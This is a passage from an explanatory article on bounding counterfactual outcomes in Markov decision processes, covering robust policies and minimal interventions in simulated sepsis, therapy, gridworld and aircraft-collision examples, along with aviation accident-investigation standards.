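In the example, neither state 0 nor state 2 may become more likely than it is for a new case. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so they must be exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max SCM violates the assumption that neither may rise, so the bounds do not cover it. Despite its name, this assumption differs from monotonicity in the two-drug trial, which means that drug B never kills anyone whom A would have spared.

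The table gives the upper limits for overlapping outcomes under both assumptions. Here *r* is the probability that a new case in the replayed state would reach the recorded outcome.

| Next state in the replay | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| The recorded outcome | *r*/*q*, or 1 if that is smaller |
| An outcome that stability excludes | 0 |
| Any other outcome that was possible in the record | *p* |
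| An outcome that was impossible in the record | *p*/*q*, or 1 − *r* if that is smaller |

The lowest probability of a state is 1 minus the sum of the other states' highest probabilities, or 0 if that is negative. For the recorded outcome, it is never less than *r*.

Lally and colleagues illustrate the formulas with an action that leads to a bad, good or fair state with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and an alternative that leads to the same states with probabilities 0.08, 0.1 and 0.82. In the record, the original action led to the bad state. The next table shows what could have happened under the alternative, with the assumptions added one at a time.

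| Outcome under the alternative | New case | No assumptions | Stability only | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.08 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.18 to 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.82 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.82 | 0.38 |

If the bad, good and fair states score 0, 2 and 1, the original action is better for a new case, with an expected score of 1.4 against 1.02 for the alternative. For the recorded case, the alternative would have been better, because repeating the original action would certainly have led to the bad state again, while the alternative had at least a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. So an explanation of what would have helped one individual can be bad advice for the next.

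### The two-drug patient again

The trial's death rates alone show only that the patient who died on drug A would have had a chance of between 0.5 and 1 of living on drug B. Adding both assumptions narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.8. The upper limit falls because of counterfactual monotonicity. Survival was possible on A but did not occur, so it can't be more likely for this patient on B than it is for a new patient on B, which is 0.8.

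A range remains because Lally and colleagues impose stability only on the transition that was recorded. Oberst and Sontag require it for every outcome that could have been recorded, and they proved that with two treatments and two outcomes this implies monotonicity, which gives exactly 0.5. For a patient who died on A, survival is relatively more likely on B, so stability at that transition excludes nothing. The answer of 0.5 depends on what stability implies about the patients who lived on A, namely that none of them would have died on B, and the calculation for the dead patient leaves this out. The bounds are still valid for anyone who believes stability holds for every possible outcome, but they are wider than that belief justifies.

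The upper limit of 0.8 is harder to defend. Suppose A is a small volume of fluid and B a large one. Some patients die on A because they needed more fluid, and others die on B because their hearts can't cope with so much. A patient who died on A would then have been less likely than a new patient to die on B, so their chance of surviving on B would have been above 0.8. Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out, but such opposite dangers arise wherever a dose can be too low or too high, as with fluids in sepsis or insulin in diabetes.

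Lally and colleagues say users can drop either assumption if an expert thinks it doesn't apply. They give formulas for stability alone and for no assumptions. For a question about doses, it would be sensible to start without counterfactual monotonicity.

### Planning for the worst case

Computing the limits for every step, state and action gives an interval counterfactual MDP, in which each probability has a lower and an upper limit. Finding the best policy for it takes a variant of dynamic programming called pessimistic value iteration. The value of state *s* at step *t* is

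V<sub>t</sub>(s) = max over actions *a* of min over permitted probabilities *P* of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) × V<sub>t+1</sub>(s′)]

The program starts at the last step and works back. For each state and action, it gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst next state up to its upper limit, then to the next worst, until the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities give the lowest expected reward for that action, and the program picks the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

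In the example with bad, good and fair states, the worst case for the alternative action is a probability of 0.8 for the bad state and 0.2 for the fair one. That gives an expected score of 0.2, compared with 0 for the recorded action. Dropping both assumptions makes the ranges a good deal wider but doesn't change the worst-case score, because the bad state still can't have a probability above 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 has to go to a state that scores at least 1.

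The policy's expected reward under the true SCM can't be lower than the value the program computes, if the MDP is right and any added assumptions are true. The guarantee covers the average over the noise that the record leaves undetermined, so a single replay can still do worse.

The three invented therapy sessions, in which the patient relapsed in session 1 and never recovered, show what such a policy recommends. The best single change was activation in session 2 under the Gumbel-max SCM, but activation in session 1 under another SCM. If we assume only the MDP, the bounds for the two changes are as follows.

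| Single change | Lowest expected score | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None, as recorded | 1 | 1 |
| Activation in session 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Activation in session 2 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The pessimistic choice is to change session 2, which helps under every compatible SCM. Changing session 1 could have prevented the whole episode or done nothing, depending on the SCM. A therapist would learn more from seeing both ranges than from the recommendation alone, which hides the possibility that the decision in session 1 did the most harm.

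Without a limit on the number of changes, the two themes tie in session 1 because the patient relapses under either in the worst case. The program therefore has no basis for choosing activation, although activation might have helped and restructuring could not. To break such ties, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, look among the policies with the best worst case for one that also does as well as possible under less unfavorable probabilities. They prove that such a policy always exists and that finding it takes only a manageable amount of extra computation. In the therapy example, it would choose activation in session 1.

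Pessimism also keeps a replay close to the record. As long as the policy repeats the recorded decisions, the next state is known from the record, but any departure makes it uncertain. The policy therefore departs only when even the worst result of doing so is an improvement. Tsirtsis and colleagues limited the number of changes for this purpose, and Kazemi and colleagues used a window of steps, but pessimism makes a separate limit unnecessary. A policy that repeats the record is not necessarily evidence that the recorded decisions were good, because it may only mean that no alternative was better under every SCM.

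### Tests on grids and simulated patients

Lally and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with known transition probabilities. They used two versions of the four-by-four grid with a dangerous square, in which a move goes the intended way 90 per cent and 40 per cent of the time, respectively. They also used Frozen Lake, a similar grid with several holes, and Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with a reward at every step ranging from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge.

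They first checked the bounds on averages. In the less predictable grid, they recorded up to 100 runs of a poor policy and bounded the reward each run would have earned under a better policy. The averages of the lower and upper bounds enclosed the better policy's true expected reward, and the Gumbel-max estimate was also close to it. This was expected because every SCM that fits the MDP gives the same average, so the check confirms that both methods are sound but can't show which is better.

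The main test compared the worst-case rewards of two policies. For each problem, they recorded 100 runs with random actions. For each run, they computed a robust policy by pessimistic value iteration and another policy from the Gumbel-max SCM, then found the lowest expected total reward each could have under any SCM within the bounds. The table gives the averages, along with the average width of the bounds and the time needed to build the counterfactual MDPs.

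| | Grid, 90 per cent | Grid, 40 per cent | Frozen Lake | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, robust policy | 346 | −81.4 | 37.3 | 1,660 |
| Worst case, Gumbel-max policy | 304 | −230 | 2.56 | −85.4 |
| Width of bounds, both assumptions | 0.082 | 0.552 | 0.307 | 0.138 |
| Width of bounds, no assumptions | 0.100 | 0.646 | 0.359 | 0.140 |
| Seconds, bounds | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 688 |
| Seconds, Gumbel-max | 56.1 | 54.5 | 100 | 2,940 |

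The robust policy was bound to do at least as well in this comparison because it maximises the worst case, so the useful result is the size of the gap. In the sepsis simulator, a policy that looks best under the Gumbel-max SCM can have an expected total of −85.4 under another SCM that fits equally well, whereas the robust policy would have guaranteed 1,660. The Gumbel-max policy's worst case also varied more between patients, with a standard deviation of 2,860 compared with 1,010. However, the recorded treatments were random, which left more room for improvement than if competent doctors had chosen them.

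Lally and colleagues also examined three runs of each problem: one that fell slightly short of the best, one that narrowly avoided disaster and one that ended in disaster. They drew 200 sets of probabilities at random within the bounds and replayed each policy 10,000 times on every set. Averages over these draws are less informative than the worst cases, because there is no reason to think the true SCM resembles a random draw.

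In the more predictable grid, the two policies were nearly identical. In the less predictable grid, the robust policy kept to the record for both the run that fell slightly short and the near miss. Its lowest total in any replay was 19 for the run that fell short and 14 for the near miss. The Gumbel-max policy departed from the record in those runs for a chance at a higher total, and its lowest totals were −88 and −598, respectively. For the run that ended in the dangerous square, both policies had to depart from the record, and both had a lowest total of −698.

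This pattern may come from how Gumbel-max treats the recorded outcome. With two possible outcomes, it keeps the recorded one in as many cases as the probabilities allow. For someone who died, it therefore gives the lowest possible chance of rescue, which is already pessimistic. After a good outcome, it gives the highest possible chance that the outcome would have stayed good under a different action, so departing from a successful record looks safer than it would under other SCMs.

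Both policies repeated the recorded treatment for the sepsis patient who narrowly escaped death. For the patient whose treatment was slightly suboptimal, the robust policy was safer because its lowest results were not as low as the Gumbel-max policy's.

Neither method found a reliably better treatment for the patient who died. Repeating the original treatment would have led to the same death, so both policies changed it. The Gumbel-max policy did better on average, but results for both policies ranged down to −1,000, the score for death. The lowest total in any replay was −7,150 for the robust policy and −9,050 for the Gumbel-max policy. Lally and colleagues note that many states in the simulator are equally likely to lead to good and poor outcomes. When the alternatives are that uncertain, the lower limits are close to 0 and no treatment can guarantee an improvement. People most want an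 explanation in cases like this, but a range that reflects the uncertainty may be of little use to them.

### What the added assumptions buy

The two assumptions hardly narrowed the bounds, and for sepsis the average width fell only from 0.140 to 0.138. Lally and colleagues take this as evidence that the assumptions don't exclude too many SCMs. The small change also weakens their reason for adding the assumptions, which was that the bounds would otherwise be too wide.

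In a separate set of 100 runs, dropping both assumptions lowered the robust policy's worst-case value from 1,640 to 1,630 for sepsis, from 345 to 332 for the 90 per cent grid, from −84.5 to −102 for the 40 per cent grid and from 37.1 to 32.8 for Frozen Lake. These values are all still better than the Gumbel-max policy's worst cases in the main test. Someone who doubts that counterfactual monotonicity applies to drug doses can therefore drop it in these problems and lose little worst-case value. The loss is small partly because both assumptions apply only where the replay and the record share possible next states, and a replay that has moved away from the record may share none.

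The average width of the bounds can be small even when the answer for a patient is uncertain, because the average gives unlikely transitions the same weight as likely ones. Unlikely transitions have narrow bounds unless the recorded move was also unlikely. For example, if a move has probability 0.01 in the new case and the recorded move had probability 0.5, the counterfactual probability of the new move can't exceed 0.02. A sepsis patient has many unlikely next states, which may be why the bounds for sepsis look narrower than those for the 40 per cent grid, even though the patient who died had no guaranteed improvement.

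The formulas were between 4 and 251 times faster than Gumbel-max, which estimates each probability by sampling noise many times. The speedup was smallest for sepsis, where the formulas took about 11 minutes and Gumbel-max took 49. Speed is no longer a reason to prefer a single SCM, at least for problems of this size.

Unlike Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim's optimisation, the short formulas can't allow for hidden confounders. They also require a finite list of states, and the patient's recorded state must contain everything that matters for the next step.

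In a simulator, the program defines the transition probabilities exactly. For real patients, someone has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates change the limits. In the example where both probabilities were 0.9, the lower limit was 0.889. If the true probabilities were 0.8, the lower limit would be 0.75, and a guarantee based on 0.889 would be false. In their later paper, Lally and colleagues therefore look for limits that hold for every MDP consistent with the data as well as for every SCM.

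## The fewest changes that would have saved the patient, with a model learned from data

In their later paper, Lally and colleagues jointly address uncertainty about which SCM is true for the septic patient and whether the estimated probabilities are right. A changed dose that prevents the bad outcome under the estimated probabilities might not prevent it under other probabilities that fit the same records.

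Such an estimate can mislead, as it does for the aggressive treatment that Ji and colleagues traced to six patients. All six survived, while 13 of the 161 patients on the usual treatment died. A model that takes these shares as exact implies that the aggressive treatment would certainly have saved any of the 13, because in the model nobody on it dies. But the 95 per cent interval for six survivors out of six includes death rates of up to 46 per cent, and at that rate the aggressive treatment might have saved none of the 13.

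Lally and colleagues therefore look for a change of treatment that would have helped under every set of probabilities consistent with the records, whichever SCM is true. They also want to change as few of the recorded decisions as possible.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose therapists in the invented therapy example used behavioural activation in 100 sessions with high-severity patients, and 50 of those patients improved. The estimated probability of improvement is then 0.5.

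Lally and colleagues put a range around each estimate with the Clopper-Pearson method. For 50 improvements in 100 sessions, the 95 per cent interval is 0.40 to 0.60. The lower end is the probability of improvement at which 50 or more improvements would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper end is the probability at which 50 or fewer would have that chance.

A policy depends on many such intervals, and if each had a 95 per cent chance of being right, some would probably be wrong. Lally and colleagues require at least a 90 per cent chance that all of them are right, so they divide the remaining 10 per cent equally among the uncertain probabilities. The therapy example has eight of these, one for each combination of two severities, two themes and two results, so each interval may be wrong 1.25 per cent of the time, and the range widens to 0.37 to 0.63. Hoeffding's inequality, which the survey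 *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists as another way to build such intervals, would give 0.34 to 0.66.

An interval MDP is an MDP whose probabilities are known only within such ranges. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives the reasoning for this way of learning one. Because the next state depends only on the present state and action, an analyst can treat every recorded move as an independent trial. This assumption fails if the state leaves out something lasting, such as diabetes in the simulated ward. Several moves by one patient then provide less information than the same number from different patients, so the intervals are too narrow.

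If nobody has tried an action in some state, the standard rule in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) gives every next state a probability range from 0 to 1. A pessimistic planner must then assume that an untried dose leads to the worst possible state. Oberst and Sontag got a similar effect by assuming that untried actions kill the patient.

Lally and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows which transitions are possible and has to estimate only their probabilities. They give every possible transition a probability of at least 0.01, or 0.0001 in the sepsis simulator, because the formulas divide by the probability of the recorded transition. They chose the lower figure for sepsis because the simulator's rarest transition has about that probability, but an analyst working with real patients wouldn't know the corresponding figure.

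### Limits for every MDP and every SCM

For an MDP with known probabilities, Lally and colleagues already had formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities. For an interval MDP, they search its members for the one with the lowest lower limit and the one with the highest upper limit. Let *q* be the lower end of the range for the recorded move, and let *p*<sub>low</sub> and *p*<sub>high</sub> be the ends of the range for the move in question. When no next state could follow both the recorded pair of state and action and the replayed pair, the limits are:

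- highest: *p*<sub>high</sub>/*q*, or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1
- lowest: (*p*<sub>low</sub> − (1 − *q*))/*q*, or 0 if that is negative

Both formulas use the lowest value of *q* because the fewer patients make the recorded move, the less we can infer from the overall probabilities about what those patients would have done in other circumstances. When both moves had a known probability of 0.9, the limits were 0.889 and 1. If the data only narrow each probability to between 0.85 and 0.95, the lower limit falls to 0.82.

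When some next states could follow both pairs, the formulas also assume counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. The upper limits are still exact, because some MDP within the intervals and some SCM reach them. Some of the lower limits are valid but can be below the true minimum, which can only make the result more cautious. The formula for these lower limits subtracts the highest probability of every other state from 1, and those highest values may come from different MDPs. Suppose two other states can each reach 0.4, but their combined probability can't exceed 0.7 in any single MDP. The formula then gives a lower limit of 0.2, while the true one is 0.3.

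A program can find the exact figure by solving a small optimisation problem for each such transition. Doing so changed about a fifth of the lower limits for possible transitions in the more predictable grid and about 1 per cent in the sepsis simulator, where it raised the time per patient from 141 seconds to 1,430. The exact figures had little effect on the resulting policies, so Lally and colleagues recommend the quick formula.

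The counterfactual limits also hold with at least 90 per cent confidence, because limits computed from the intervals are all correct whenever every interval contains the true probability. If someone collected the data many times and repeated the procedure, all the limits would hold at least 90 per cent of the time. This percentage is not the probability that the changed treatment would have saved this particular patient.

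The guarantee also depends on the two causal assumptions, and more data does not make them more likely to be true. Someone who doubts these assumptions can also use the two formulas above for overlapping outcomes, because the argument behind those formulas relies on neither assumption.

### Counting down the changes

Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for the best outcome achievable with a fixed number of changes. Lally and colleagues instead look for the fewest changes needed for the total reward to reach a threshold, λ, which the user chooses. A minimal robust intervention is a policy whose expected total reward is at least λ even in the worst case, and which changes at most *k* decisions on any path it could take, where *k* is the smallest number for which such a policy exists.

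To find it, the program counts changes as Tsirtsis and colleagues' algorithm did, but plans for the worst case. Let V<sub>t</sub>(s, k) be the highest expected reward that a policy can guarantee from step *t* onwards, starting in state *s* with *k* changes left:

V<sub>t</sub>(s, k) = max over actions *a* of min over permitted probabilities *P* of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) × V<sub>t+1</sub>(s′, k′)]

Here k′ equals *k* if *a* is the recorded action and *k* − 1 otherwise. When *k* is 0, only the recorded action is available. The program computes V for every *k* at once, then finds the smallest *k* for which the value at the start of the record reaches λ.

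The inner minimum uses the worst probabilities for each step, state and action separately, so the worst case may combine probabilities from different MDPs or SCMs that could not all be true together. This makes the search fast and keeps the guarantee valid, but the program may return more changes than the patient needed.

The course of three therapy sessions shows how the amount of data affects the answer. In the recorded course, the therapist used restructuring in all three sessions and the score was 1. The table gives the highest expected score that a policy can guarantee. It assumes that the observed shares equal the probabilities used earlier and that all eight intervals hold simultaneously with 90 per cent confidence.

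| Sessions observed for each severity and theme | At most one change | At most two changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| Unlimited | 1.70 | 1.94 |

Suppose the therapist asks for a score of at least 1.6. With unlimited data, a single change, using activation in session 2, is enough. With 1,000 sessions of each kind, the therapist also needs to use activation again in session 3 if the patient has not improved. With 100 of each, no number of changes guarantees the target. The therapy trial that Tsirtsis and colleagues used had five severity bands instead of two, and about 25 moves for each combination of band and theme.

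For a patient who did well, the method can instead find the fewest changes that would have brought the score below λ even under the most favourable model. These changes point to the decisions behind the success. Lally and colleagues liken their interventions to actual causes, a formal notion of which decisions brought about an outcome.

### Avoiding the fire and reaching the goal

Lally and colleagues illustrate the method on the four-by-four grid, using a run in which the agent walked into the dangerous square, here a fire. They learned the MDP from simulated paths and computed the best policy for each number of changes. They then replayed each policy in an unfavourable model chosen from those compatible with the grid's true probabilities.

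With one change, the policy alters the agent's second move and sends it back towards the start. Most of the replayed paths avoid the fire, but none reaches the goal. With two changes, the policy leaves the second move alone and alters the move that led into the fire. More than 60 per cent of the paths reach the goal.

The number of changes therefore depends on what the user counts as a good enough outcome. The better policy also doesn't simply add a change to the first policy. It repeats the second move, which a reviewer who saw only the one-change answer might conclude was the mistake.

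They did the same for a simulated sepsis patient who died, with 200 replays for each number of changes. With no changes, the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose got worse exactly as in the record. When the policy could change more treatments, the patient's readings returned to normal in more of the replays, so deaths fell and recoveries rose. With 200 replays, sampling alone could put each share of deaths or recoveries off by up to about 7 percentage points.

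In their earlier paper, Lally and colleagues found no treatment that reliably improved on the recorded outcome of a simulated patient who had died. The two results are compatible, because a treatment can reduce the share of replays that end in death without preventing death in all of them. Recovery may also be easier in the later version of the simulator. As Lally and colleagues describe it, a patient can leave with three normal vital signs once treatment has stopped, whereas Oberst and Sontag required all four.

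The replay runs for only as many steps as the patient's record, so if the patient died early, the replayed patient has little time to recover. A treatment that would have saved the patient slowly could therefore look worthless. Fixing this would require extending the record past the death and deciding which treatments count as unchanged in the added steps.

### What more data can narrow

To check the limits, Lally and colleagues again recorded 100 runs of a poor policy and calculated upper and lower limits on what each run would have earned under the best one. This time they learned the probabilities from 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 simulated paths. The average limits should contain the best policy's true expected reward, which is 333 in the grid where moves go the intended way 90 per cent of the time and −40.1 in the grid where they do so 40 per cent of the time.

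| Paths used to learn the MDP | Grid, 90 per cent: limits | Width | Grid, 40 per cent: limits | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 to 398 | 215 | −284 to 144 | 428 |
| 100,000 | 228 to 392 | 164 | −232 to 125 | 357 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 to 389 | 148 | −221 to 119 | 340 |
| True probabilities known | 249 to 387 | 138 | −192 to 102 | 294 |

All the limits enclose the true value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that more data may reduce the uncertainty in learned probabilities, and the widths shrink as expected. But the last row contains only causal uncertainty, which accounts for about two thirds of the width even with 10,000 paths. A hundred times as much data removes most of the rest but does not reduce the causal uncertainty.

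For the remaining tests, Lally and colleagues learned each MDP from 100,000 paths. In the two grids and Frozen Lake, the rewards the policies could guarantee were close to those with the true probabilities. For sepsis they were slightly lower, because having more uncertain probabilities makes each interval wider.

They also extended the Gumbel-max SCM to interval MDPs, so that it too allowed for statistical uncertainty, and compared the two methods. In the 90 per cent grid, their policy guaranteed an average of 283 over all compatible SCMs, the same as a policy computed from the true probabilities, while the Gumbel-max policy guaranteed 227. In Frozen Lake, their policy guaranteed 34.6 and the Gumbel-max policy −4.80. So allowing for errors in the probabilities didn't protect the Gumbel-max policy from errors in the SCM.

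The number of changes is the most important comparison for explanations. For 100 runs of each problem and a range of thresholds, Lally and colleagues computed the fewest changes that would reach the threshold. Learning the MDP from data raised this number only slightly. The Gumbel-max method often gave a smaller number, particularly in the 90 per cent grid, and they conclude that it underestimates how much has to change. This conclusion rests on their requirement that the changes work under every SCM. If the Gumbel-max SCM were the true one, the smaller number could be right.

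They have no such comparison for sepsis, because the Gumbel-max calculation would have taken too long. It had needed 49 minutes per recorded patient even with known probabilities. With intervals, the program has to infer the noise again for every possible next state, once for the lower limit and once for the upper, with 10,000 draws each time. Their own method took 141 seconds per patient. On the grids and Frozen Lake, both methods took about two seconds. The evidence that Gumbel-max gives too few changes therefore comes only from problems that don't involve patients.

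### From simulated paths to hospital records

In all these tests, a simulator produced the data. A hundred thousand paths is more than most hospital studies could supply. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez started with 20,926 sepsis patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their vasopressin rule from 3,608. The simulated paths were also unusually informative because the policy that made decisions chose a random action half the time, so it tried many treatments that a competent doctor would avoid. Hospital records contain few examples of unusual doses, which are often the doses a reviewer asks about.

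Even 100,000 paths can be too little data for a large model. The full sepsis simulator has 1,440 states and eight actions, or 11,520 state-action combinations. If each path had ten steps, the average combination would appear about 87 times. Common states appear far more often, which may explain why the results for sepsis held up so well. Rare states hardly appear at all, and a patient who died in an unusual way probably passed through some of them.

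Knowing which transitions are possible also helps the method, mainly by ruling out events that nobody has seen. Without this knowledge, an analyst would have to allow any of the 1,440 states to follow every combination of state and action, which gives about 16.6 million transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* divides the permitted error over all of them, but this would make the intervals only about three times as wide as ordinary 95 per cent ones. Unseen events would be a greater problem. If 100 patients in one state had received a dose and none had died at the next step, the upper limit on the risk of death would still be about 18 per cent. A pessimistic planner would have to use that figure, and might reject a harmless dose.

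Lally and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to assume a minimum probability for any possible transition and infer from the data which transitions are possible. A clinician would then have to defend that minimum. If it were set too high, the model would leave out rare complications.

The method also needs records free of hidden confounding. In the example of the patients with mottled skin, the Clopper-Pearson interval would converge on the misleading death rate of 42 per cent instead of the true 30, and the method would give the wrong limits with 90 per cent confidence. Lally and colleagues leave this problem to future work, along with continuous measurements and states that the doctor can only partly observe.

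If all these conditions were met and the method found that two changes would have been enough, the program would still return a policy, as in the therapy study, so the two changes may fall at different steps in different replays. A doctor reviewing the death would probably expect a list instead, such as antibiotics at step 3 and a vasopressor at step 5.

For three therapy sessions, such a policy can be stated in one sentence. For sepsis, Lally and colleagues draw one chart for each number of changes. Each chart shows 200 replayed courses, with separate rows for the four vital signs and the three treatments. The charts show where the changes tend to fall, but it is harder to tell from them what the doctor should have done at a particular hour, because that depends on how the patient would have responded up to then.

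## Two aircraft on a collision course

Air accident investigators have written rules for deciding what contributed to an accident, some of them counterfactual. Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology*, an event or condition is a contributing factor if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have arisen.

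"Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66 per cent, which the ATSB places between the legal standards of "balance of probabilities" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Investigators who lack the evidence to meet that standard can still report an event as an "other factor that increased risk", which leaves open whether it contributed. They can rarely calculate these probabilities and usually have to judge them. According to the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, some people have raised concerns about the standard of proof.

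These rules work well with a range of counterfactual probabilities. If the lowest possible chance that a different command would have prevented a collision is above 66 per cent, the recorded command contributed, whichever SCM is true. If the range extends to both sides of 66 per cent, the verdict depends on the SCM, and the command belongs among the other factors. The patient who died on drug A would be an example of the second case, because the chance of surviving on drug B was between 50 and 100 per cent.

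The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues in *Removal of causes in final reports* that calling an error a "cause" always implies blame, and that errors are very easy to judge in hindsight. It prefers "contributing factors". The same objection applies to a computed list of the fewest changes to a pilot's commands that would have prevented a collision. As with the therapists' decisions, a command on the list may not have been a mistake, because the pilot did not know how the encounter would end.

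Regulators want explanations mainly to help them decide whether to allow a learned system into service. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that separates explainability for development and after operations from explainability during operation. EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and it covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA left "advanced automation" for later, and that category would probably include an aircraft whose policy issues every command.

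In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability and human oversight among the subjects they cover. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA says that the evidence for introducing an AI system, which includes explainability, should be proportionate to the system's impact on safety and operations.

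Examining the policy may be enough to explain a command, but the ATSB's test also requires a model of how both aircraft would have moved after a different command.

### A grid with two aircraft

Lally and colleagues used the same aircraft problem in both their papers. They adapted it from an example for PRISM, a model-checking program that calculates how likely a system with random behaviour is to reach a given state. The PRISM version covers only the chance of reaching a goal, so they added rewards.

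The controlled aircraft moves one unit across a grid at each step, and its policy chooses whether to climb, descend or hold its altitude. The command succeeds with a fixed probability. A second aircraft approaches and independently climbs, descends or holds. Every run ends when the controlled aircraft either reaches the far side safely, which earns 100 points, or collides, which loses 100. At each step before then, it earns a reward that increases with the distance between the two aircraft.

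Lally and colleagues don't state the probability that a command succeeds, so the figures in this encounter are invented. A command to climb or descend moves the aircraft one level with probability 0.8 and otherwise has no effect, while a command to hold always works. The other aircraft stays at the same altitude with probability 0.5, climbs with probability 0.25 and descends with probability 0.25.

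The controlled aircraft starts at level 3 and the other at level 5. In the first step, the policy holds the controlled aircraft at level 3, and the other aircraft descends to level 4. In the second step, both stay level. In the third step, just before they pass, the policy commands a climb. The climb succeeds, the other aircraft stays at level 4, and they collide.

Without added assumptions, the probability that holding at the third step would have prevented the recorded collision is between 0.375 and 1. In a new encounter, an aircraft that held at level 3 would be hit only if the other descended, which has probability 0.25, so it would be safe 75 per cent of the time. In the recorded encounter, what actually happened had probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. By the formula for bounds without added assumptions, the chance of a collision after holding could therefore be as high as 0.25/0.4 = 0.625,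 or as low as 0.

The table gives the chance of avoiding the collision for each command at the third step. "Both assumptions" means counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. The last column assumes that the other aircraft would have moved as it did in the record, and that any command would have taken effect, as the climb did.

| Command at step 3 | New encounter | No assumptions | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max | Other aircraft moves as recorded |
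|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, as recorded | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 0.75 | 0.375 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Descend | 0.95 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

Descending passes the ATSB's threshold of 66 per cent in every column. Holding passes under some assumptions but not others. The ATSB's definition refers to what would have happened if the factor had been absent, but the policy has three commands, so not climbing could mean either descending or holding. An investigator would have to say which one the comparison uses.

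The last column shows a problem with the others. Lally and colleagues' formulas treat the positions of both aircraft as a single state with a single noise term, so they allow SCMs in which a different command to one aircraft would have changed what the other did, even though the other moves independently. If we take independence to mean that the other aircraft would have done the same whatever the command, it stays at level 4, and an aircraft holding at level 3 is certain to be safe.

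Counterfactual monotonicity rules out this natural answer. The controlled aircraft could have ended up at level 3 with the other at level 4, because the climb might have failed. Independence makes that outcome certain in the replay. But because the outcome was possible and did not occur, monotonicity limits its probability in the replay to at most 50 per cent, which is its probability for a new aircraft that holds.

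The Gumbel-max SCM goes wrong in a similar way. In its replay, the other aircraft has only a 50 per cent chance of staying level, even though it stayed level in the recorded encounter. Both problems disappear if the modeller gives each aircraft its own noise term and replays the other aircraft's recorded track unchanged. The modeller must know that the other aircraft doesn't respond to the first, but needs no more data.

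### Worst cases over a hundred encounters

Both papers start from 100 recorded encounters. In the first, Lally and colleagues knew the transition probabilities, and the recorded commands were random. In the second, they learned the probabilities from simulated paths, and only about half of the recorded commands were random. The table gives the average worst-case value of each method's policy, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the average time to build the counterfactual model.

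| | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, probabilities known | −99.0 (380) | −221 (421) |
| Second paper, probabilities known | −11.1 (326) | not reported |
| Second paper, probabilities learned | −24.6 (344) | −78.3 (408) |
| Seconds, first paper | 7.0 | 74.3 |
| Seconds, second paper, probabilities learned | 10.0 | 293 |

The values in the second paper are probably higher because the better policy produced better initial records. In that paper, having to learn the probabilities led to a loss of 13.5 points, and relying on the Gumbel-max SCM led to a loss of another 53.7, so the wrong causal model did more harm in this problem than the limited data.

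The standard deviations, which reflect how much the recorded encounters differ, are several times larger than the gaps between the methods. In individual replays, the total reward ranged from a few hundred points for a safe crossing down to −776 for a collision. A total that low suggests that the model deducts the penalty again at each step after the collision. Some records can be repeated safely or repaired with confidence and others can't, so an average such as −99 may not be close to the value for any particular encounter.

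Lally and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0163 for the difference in the first paper, but their test treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples. Both methods started from the same 100 records, and by design the robust policy can't have a lower worst case than the other policy on any of them. The robust policy is therefore safer by this measure despite the large spread in the results. The size of its average advantage is uncertain, though, because another 100 encounters could give a noticeably different figure.

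The methods tied on the three encounters that Lally and colleagues examined individually. In one, the aircraft crossed safely but earned less than it could have. Neither policy changed anything, and the lowest total in any replay was 231 for both. The other two encounters ended in collisions, one with a higher total than the other. Both policies improved on these records and earned identical rewards. Lally and colleagues think this is probably because any policy that crosses safely takes the same number of steps and so earns about the same.

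The changed commands made a collision less likely, but the lowest total was still −776 for both policies in both collision cases, so some replays ended in a crash. We can infer little about the choice of SCM from the ties, because three encounters can easily miss the ones in which it matters. The averages over 100 encounters show that such encounters exist.

Removing the added assumptions hurt the robust policy more here than in any of the other problems. In a separate set of 100 records, the policy's worst-case value was −104 with both assumptions, −182 with stability alone and −187 with neither. Almost all of the loss came from dropping counterfactual monotonicity, although the average width of the bounds rose only from 0.180 to 0.190. Lally and colleagues suspect that particular transitions are responsible, because monotonicity considerably tightened the bounds on many transitions that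 end a run.

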